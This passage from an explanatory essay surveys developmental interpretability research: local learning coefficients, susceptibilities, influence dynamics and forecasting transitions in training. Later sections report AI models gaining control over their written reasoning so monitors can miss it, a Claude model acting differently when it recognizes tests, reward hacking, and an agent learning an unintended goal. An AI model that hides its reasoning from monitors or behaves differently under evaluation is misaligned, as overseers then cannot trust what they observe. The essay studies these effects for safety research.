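
The refined LLCs of a model's parts need not add up to the LLC of the whole model. For example, the loss w₁²w₂² has an LLC of 1/2 at w₁ = w₂ = 0. But with w₂ held at zero, the loss is zero for every w₁, so the refined LLC of w₁ is 0. By symmetry, the refined LLC of w₂ is also 0. Measuring each head separately could therefore miss a structure that depends on two heads together.

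The researchers tracked the refined LLC of all 16 heads in the two-layer language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into five stages. The heads' curves started out similar and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the heads' functions. Some heads attended to the previous token, some to the current one, and some were induction heads. The rest were "multigram" heads, which memorize common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps. In the second layer, heads with higher refined LLCs tended to have memorized more sequences.

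Changing the data allowed more specific predictions. Because code repeats variable names and syntax, the researchers expected induction heads to have higher values on code than on ordinary text and multigram heads to have lower ones, and both predictions held. The two induction heads had almost the same value on ordinary text, but one was clearly higher on code, suggesting that it had specialized in patterns common in code. The researchers then disabled each head and looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most. The examples for the head with the higher value contained more punctuation and special characters. The measurement had led to the discovery of something previously unknown about the model, which the LLC of the whole network had not done in stages LM5 and LR5.

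The researchers say that they can't guarantee the accuracy of these estimates in a transformer, but have reason to trust the order of two heads. That order needs checking at several localization strengths, because changing this setting can reverse the order of two networks. Measuring on narrower data, such as code alone, creates another problem, because the definition requires the checkpoint to be at a local minimum of the loss on the chosen data. A model trained on mixed text is unlikely to be at a minimum for code, since it could usually improve on code by getting slightly worse at everything else. So even a fully trained model has the same slope problem on code as a mid-training checkpoint.

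### Susceptibilities: how a network responds to its data

A susceptibility measures how some property of a network, averaged over nearby parameters, responds when one kind of data becomes slightly more common. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a material's magnetization responds to an external field. The property might be the refined LLC of an attention head or the loss on a benchmark. Calculating its susceptibility to one training example requires no retraining:

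1. Run the sampler around a checkpoint.
2. At each set of parameters it visits, record the property, φ, and the loss on the example minus the average training loss, Δ.
3. Compute the covariance of φ and Δ over the visited parameters, and reverse its sign: χ = −Cov(φ, Δ).

Suppose the sampler visits three points where Δ is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the benchmark loss is 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The covariance is about 0.007, so χ is about −0.007. Giving the example more weight makes parameters with a high loss on it less probable. Here those parameters also have a higher benchmark loss, so the average benchmark loss should fall.

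Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used susceptibilities to correct a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers during training. Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. This one was built on Google's 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2 and trained on about 75,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. For each pair, the researchers computed the susceptibility of the loss on three parts of a benchmark. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is correct in the Easy part and incorrect in the Hard part. In the Normal part, both answers have the same style.

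They then solved for weights on the training pairs that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard. Retraining with these weights raised accuracy on the Hard part from 42.4%, which is worse than guessing, to 56.6%. Accuracy on the Easy part fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and the overall score hardly changed. These figures are averages over five seeds.

The weights also helped the researchers explain a side effect. On safety questions that a model should answer rather than refuse, accuracy in the Easy part fell by 44 percentage points. The researchers traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer had been preferred to a short refusal, and to which the method had given low weights. When they reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13 points. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the suspected cause removed most of the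 effect.

However, the theory covers only small changes to the data, and these changes were large. About 5% of the weights became negative, which the researchers handled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. They acknowledge that the theory gives only the direction of the change, and that the method's success at this strength is an empirical finding. They also chose the target and the strength after trying several on the same benchmark.

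The study is good evidence that researchers can run the sampler on a model of this size and get useful results, but it describes only the finished reward model, so it doesn't show how the model developed. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. At that rate, computing them for 100 checkpoints would take about 200,000 hours.

### Influence between tokens during training

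Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, did follow a closely related quantity through training. They used the covariance between the losses on two pieces of text to measure how learning one influences the other. If the parameters near a checkpoint fall into two groups, A and B, the covariance has an extra term:

p(1 − p) × (difference between A and B in loss on text 1) × (difference between A and B in loss on text 2),

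where p is the probability of group A. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. If the Bayesian posterior switches from one group to the other, influence may therefore peak during the switch, especially between texts on which the two groups differ most.

The first test used a deep linear network learning facts about a few animals and plants. Examples about dogs initially helped the network learn about sparrows, because it was still separating animals from plants. The same examples interfered with learning about sparrows later, when the network was separating mammals from birds. Removing an example for a short period changed the loss most when that period included the example's predicted peak in influence.

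In Pythia models, the influence between tokens that continue an earlier pattern in the text began to strengthen around step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then fell. Lee and colleagues connect this to the known development of induction heads in Pythia. The later part of the trend fits reasonably well, but step 128 corresponds to only about 270 million tokens, while Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in most model sizes soon after 2 billion. The early rise might come from a first stage of the induction circuit, or it might have a simpler cause. For example, repeated tokens are often common words, whose losses could move together in a barely trained model.

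### Up to 6.9 billion parameters across training

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* compares LLC estimates with compressibility at checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers compressed the models in several ways, including rounding their weights to fewer bits, and measured how much compression a model could take before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher LLCs tended to tolerate less compression, and for rounding the relationship was linear over a large part of training.

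The paper also proves a theorem that makes this plausible. If a sender first describes a model and then uses it to encode n data points, the message can be within about λ log n of the shortest possible length. For a million data points, each unit of λ adds about 14 nats, or 20 bits, to that margin.

The researchers present compression as an independent check on LLC estimates in models whose true LLC is unknown. The check is useful, but two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated anyway. Curvature could also explain some of the agreement. Rounding weights to a grid with spacing s adds an error with variance s²/12 to each weight, which raises the loss by about s²C/24, where C is the trace of the Hessian. When localization is strong, the LLC estimate is also roughly proportional to C. Comparing how well the LLC and C predict compressibility at the same checkpoints would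 help separate these explanations.

The record so far looks different for model size and for the length of training observed:

| Measurement | Largest model measured | Training observed |
|---|---|---|
| Refined LLCs of attention heads | Two layers, about 3 million parameters | Whole run |
| LLC and compressibility | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Checkpoints from a run of 300 billion tokens |
| Susceptibilities of benchmark losses | Gemma 2 reward model, 9 billion parameters | One checkpoint, after training |

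Even the Pythia run is short by current standards, with about a twentieth of the tokens in OLMo 3's first stage.

In a review of its 2024 work, Timaeus said it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". It reported that even for large models, a few hundred samples from a handful of chains often gave consistent measurements. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues write that researchers have so far demonstrated refined LLCs only on toy models.

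These statements are compatible because Timaeus was mainly describing whether researchers could sample from a large model with a practical amount of computation, while the survey was describing one use of the samples. Consistency is also a weaker standard than accuracy. Timaeus cautioned that its scientific results did not establish whether the techniques would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

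### What changes in a frontier training run

Outside researchers usually can't measure a frontier run because the company keeps the checkpoints private. The company could take the measurements itself and publish them without releasing any weights. An LLC curve contains only one number per checkpoint, so publishing it would reveal far less than releasing the model would.

But the company would still have to decide which loss to use. Developers often change the data mixture during training, and many add a "mid-training" phase between general pretraining and the final stages, with more text chosen for skills such as mathematics. Each change makes the loss a different function of the parameters.

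For example, suppose a network has two parameters, both at zero, and the first data mixture gives the loss w₁². The LLC at that point is 1/2. If the developers then add mathematics to the mixture and the loss becomes w₁² + w₂², the LLC doubles to 1 although neither parameter has changed. A rule for finding stages could easily mark a boundary there.

Measuring every checkpoint on one fixed collection of text would remove this jump. But researchers would then be measuring the model on a different mixture from the one it was training on, so there would be even less reason to expect a minimum. Reporting both curves would at least separate changes in the network from changes in the loss.

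### Reinforcement learning: regret in place of loss

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, is a harder case because the model learns from its own attempts, so its data change with every update. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* replaces the loss with the regret, which is the best achievable average reward minus the average reward of the model's current policy (its rule for choosing actions). For a fixed task, the regret is a fixed function of the parameters even though the attempts keep changing.

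The researchers estimate the regret of a new policy by reweighting attempts that earlier policies made. An attempt with a probability of 2% under the old policy and 4% under the new one counts twice. They prove a version of Watanabe's free-energy formula with regret in place of loss and attempts in place of data points. It implies that an ideal learner should move from simple policies with high regret to more complex ones with lower regret. They predict that ordinary training will show the same pattern, with the LLC rising whenever the regret drops.

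They tested this with an agent, the "mouse", that searches for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. There are only 14,520 combinations of positions, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. They estimated the LLC in 25 training runs:

| Policy | Average LLC | Standard deviation |
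|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese when it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The LLC rose rapidly at each change of policy, as expected. This is a better test than looking for matching events afterwards, because the theory predicted the direction of the change and the researchers defined the policies without using the LLC. However, they chose the settings that gave the largest share of runs with both changes. With some other settings, the agent went straight from the first policy to the last.

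The LLC also fell gradually late in the final phase, while the policy hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to the network coming to represent the same policy in simpler ways. As in the toy models, a falling LLC does not necessarily mean that behaviour is changing.

The middle policy is relevant to safety because an agent that heads for the corner looks competent whenever the cheese is there. If training stopped at that point, the agent would have learned a goal its designers didn't intend. According to the theory, such a policy could last because it is simpler than the intended one.

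Extending this result from the grid to a language model is still a long way off. The theorem requires a technical condition at each policy, and the researchers prove this condition only for policies with the lowest possible regret. Their proof also assumes that no single attempt can do better than the best policy does on average from the same start. This is true in a deterministic environment like the grid but can fail when outcomes depend on chance, such as when a model searches the web or talks to a user.

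Reweighting is also difficult for long attempts. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more probable under the new policy, the attempt's weight is multiplied by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A few attempts could then dominate the estimate. Generating new attempts at every step of the sampler would avoid this but take much more computation. Changing the tasks or the reward during training would also change the regret function, just as a new data mixture changes the loss.

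### What laboratories report about their own models

OpenAI has published several studies of how training affects its ability to monitor models, and their results are behavioural. The most direct is *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues published in November 2026. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and people or other models can check it for signs of misbehaviour. The researchers studied pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-written text.

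The researchers used two indirect measures of how well monitoring a model's written reasoning would work. One was how capable a model is without writing out its reasoning, since a monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes. The other was how well a model can control what its written reasoning looks like. Models with a lower pretraining loss were better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and model-written training data could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers consider both measures imperfect, but conclude that models' reasoning will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

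An earlier OpenAI study was more reassuring on one of these measures. In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell quickly with more post-training (the training that follows pretraining) and with longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning is usually a large part of post-training, so the two studies together suggest that its effect depends on how it is done, perhaps on the tasks or the text that the model learns from. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor, which is also encouraging.

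None of this establishes what changed inside the models. If control increases during reinforcement learning, the training may have built a new mechanism or made more use of one learned in pretraining. Telling which happened would require tracking features or circuits through the same checkpoints.

Researchers have done some work on the internals of frontier models, but studying a finished model can reveal only part of how it changed during training. Barez and colleagues describe how Anthropic researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it recognized that it was being tested. The researchers found a direction in its activations that suppressed this recognition, and used it to see how the model behaved without that recognition. This was enough for the evaluation, but it doesn't show when during training the model became able to recognize tests.

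The survey also covers work from 2025 on "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. During fine-tuning, changes in a trait correlated strongly with movement along its vector. This internal measurement probably works better in fine-tuning than it would in pretraining, because features are less likely to rotate away from a fixed detector.

### Forecasts of behaviour

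According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes come before behavioural ones is retrospective. Such evidence can't establish how often the same early sign is a false alarm, because researchers started from cases where the behaviour appeared.

The best-developed attempts at forecasting use models' behaviour. In 2023, Stella Biderman and co-authors tried to forecast which training sequences a large language model would memorize before training it in full, using either smaller, fully trained models or early checkpoints of the large model itself. They argued that a forecast should above all have high recall, the share of eventually memorized sequences that it identifies. Missing a sequence could mean training an expensive model that leaks private text, whereas a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. They also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computation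 between the size of the trial model and the number of tokens used to train it.

In 2024, Snell and colleagues tried to forecast when an ability would emerge. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. They measured how far this point moved with different amounts of fine-tuning data and fitted a curve, which they call an emergence law. Fitted only to small models, the law predicted whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation, which corresponds to doubling both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. That could be useful for planning a company's next model, but a fourfold increase is small compared with the difference in computation between most developmental studies and a frontier run.

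Other forecasts concern fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the survey, Abahana and colleagues used training diagnostics, such as the uncertainty of the reward model and the diversity of the outputs, to predict reward hacking, in which a model's reward rises while the quality of its answers falls. Their predictor had an ROC-AUC of 0.82, which means that, given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, it would rank them correctly 82% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations before fine-tuning predicted its alignment scores afterwards. This is closer to the aim of developmental interpretability, although it predicts the result of fine-tuning rather than the formation of a mechanism during pretraining.

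Interventions can also test a claim on new training runs. Lee and colleagues found that induction heads formed much faster when induction patterns were given more weight just as the circuit began to form than when this was done earlier. Wang, Donoway and Murfet retrained other models using the weights they had calculated for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, without calculating new susceptibilities. Accuracy on the Hard part rose by 13.6 percentage points in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, but by only 2.8, with a standard error of 1.6, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This is a fairer test than the original result because the weights were fixed before these models trained, and it also shows how much the method's success depends on the model family.

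### A fair advance test

To test whether an internal measure can forecast a transition, researchers would have to specify, before the training run starts, the measure and its sampler settings, the checkpoints, the signal that counts as an alarm, and the behaviour it is supposed to precede. They would also have to set a deadline for the behaviour to appear, because almost any alarm would turn out to be correct if they could wait until the end of the run. Runs in which the behaviour never appears are just as important, because researchers need them to measure the rate of false alarms.

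Suppose the alarm sounds once per run and predicts a new ability within the next tenth of training. If the ability is equally likely to appear at any time, a random alarm would be right about 10% of the time, and right in all of three runs about 0.1% of the time. But abilities often appear at similar times in runs with the same settings, so someone who repeated the time from an earlier run might also be right in all three.

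The test should therefore vary something that changes when the ability appears, such as the batch size or the data mixture. For induction heads, the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to batch and context size would be a good baseline because it needs no internal measurements. For other abilities, the baselines would include forecasts from smaller models and from the ordinary loss. An internal measure would have to give earlier or more accurate warnings than these baselines to justify its extra computation.

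Small models would be enough for a first version. Researchers could calibrate the alarm on the ten public 410-million-parameter Pythia runs, including how it responds to the two that went wrong, and then test it on new runs. For a frontier run, the company could give its forecast to an outside evaluator before training and publish the forecast and the result together, whether or not the alarm was right.
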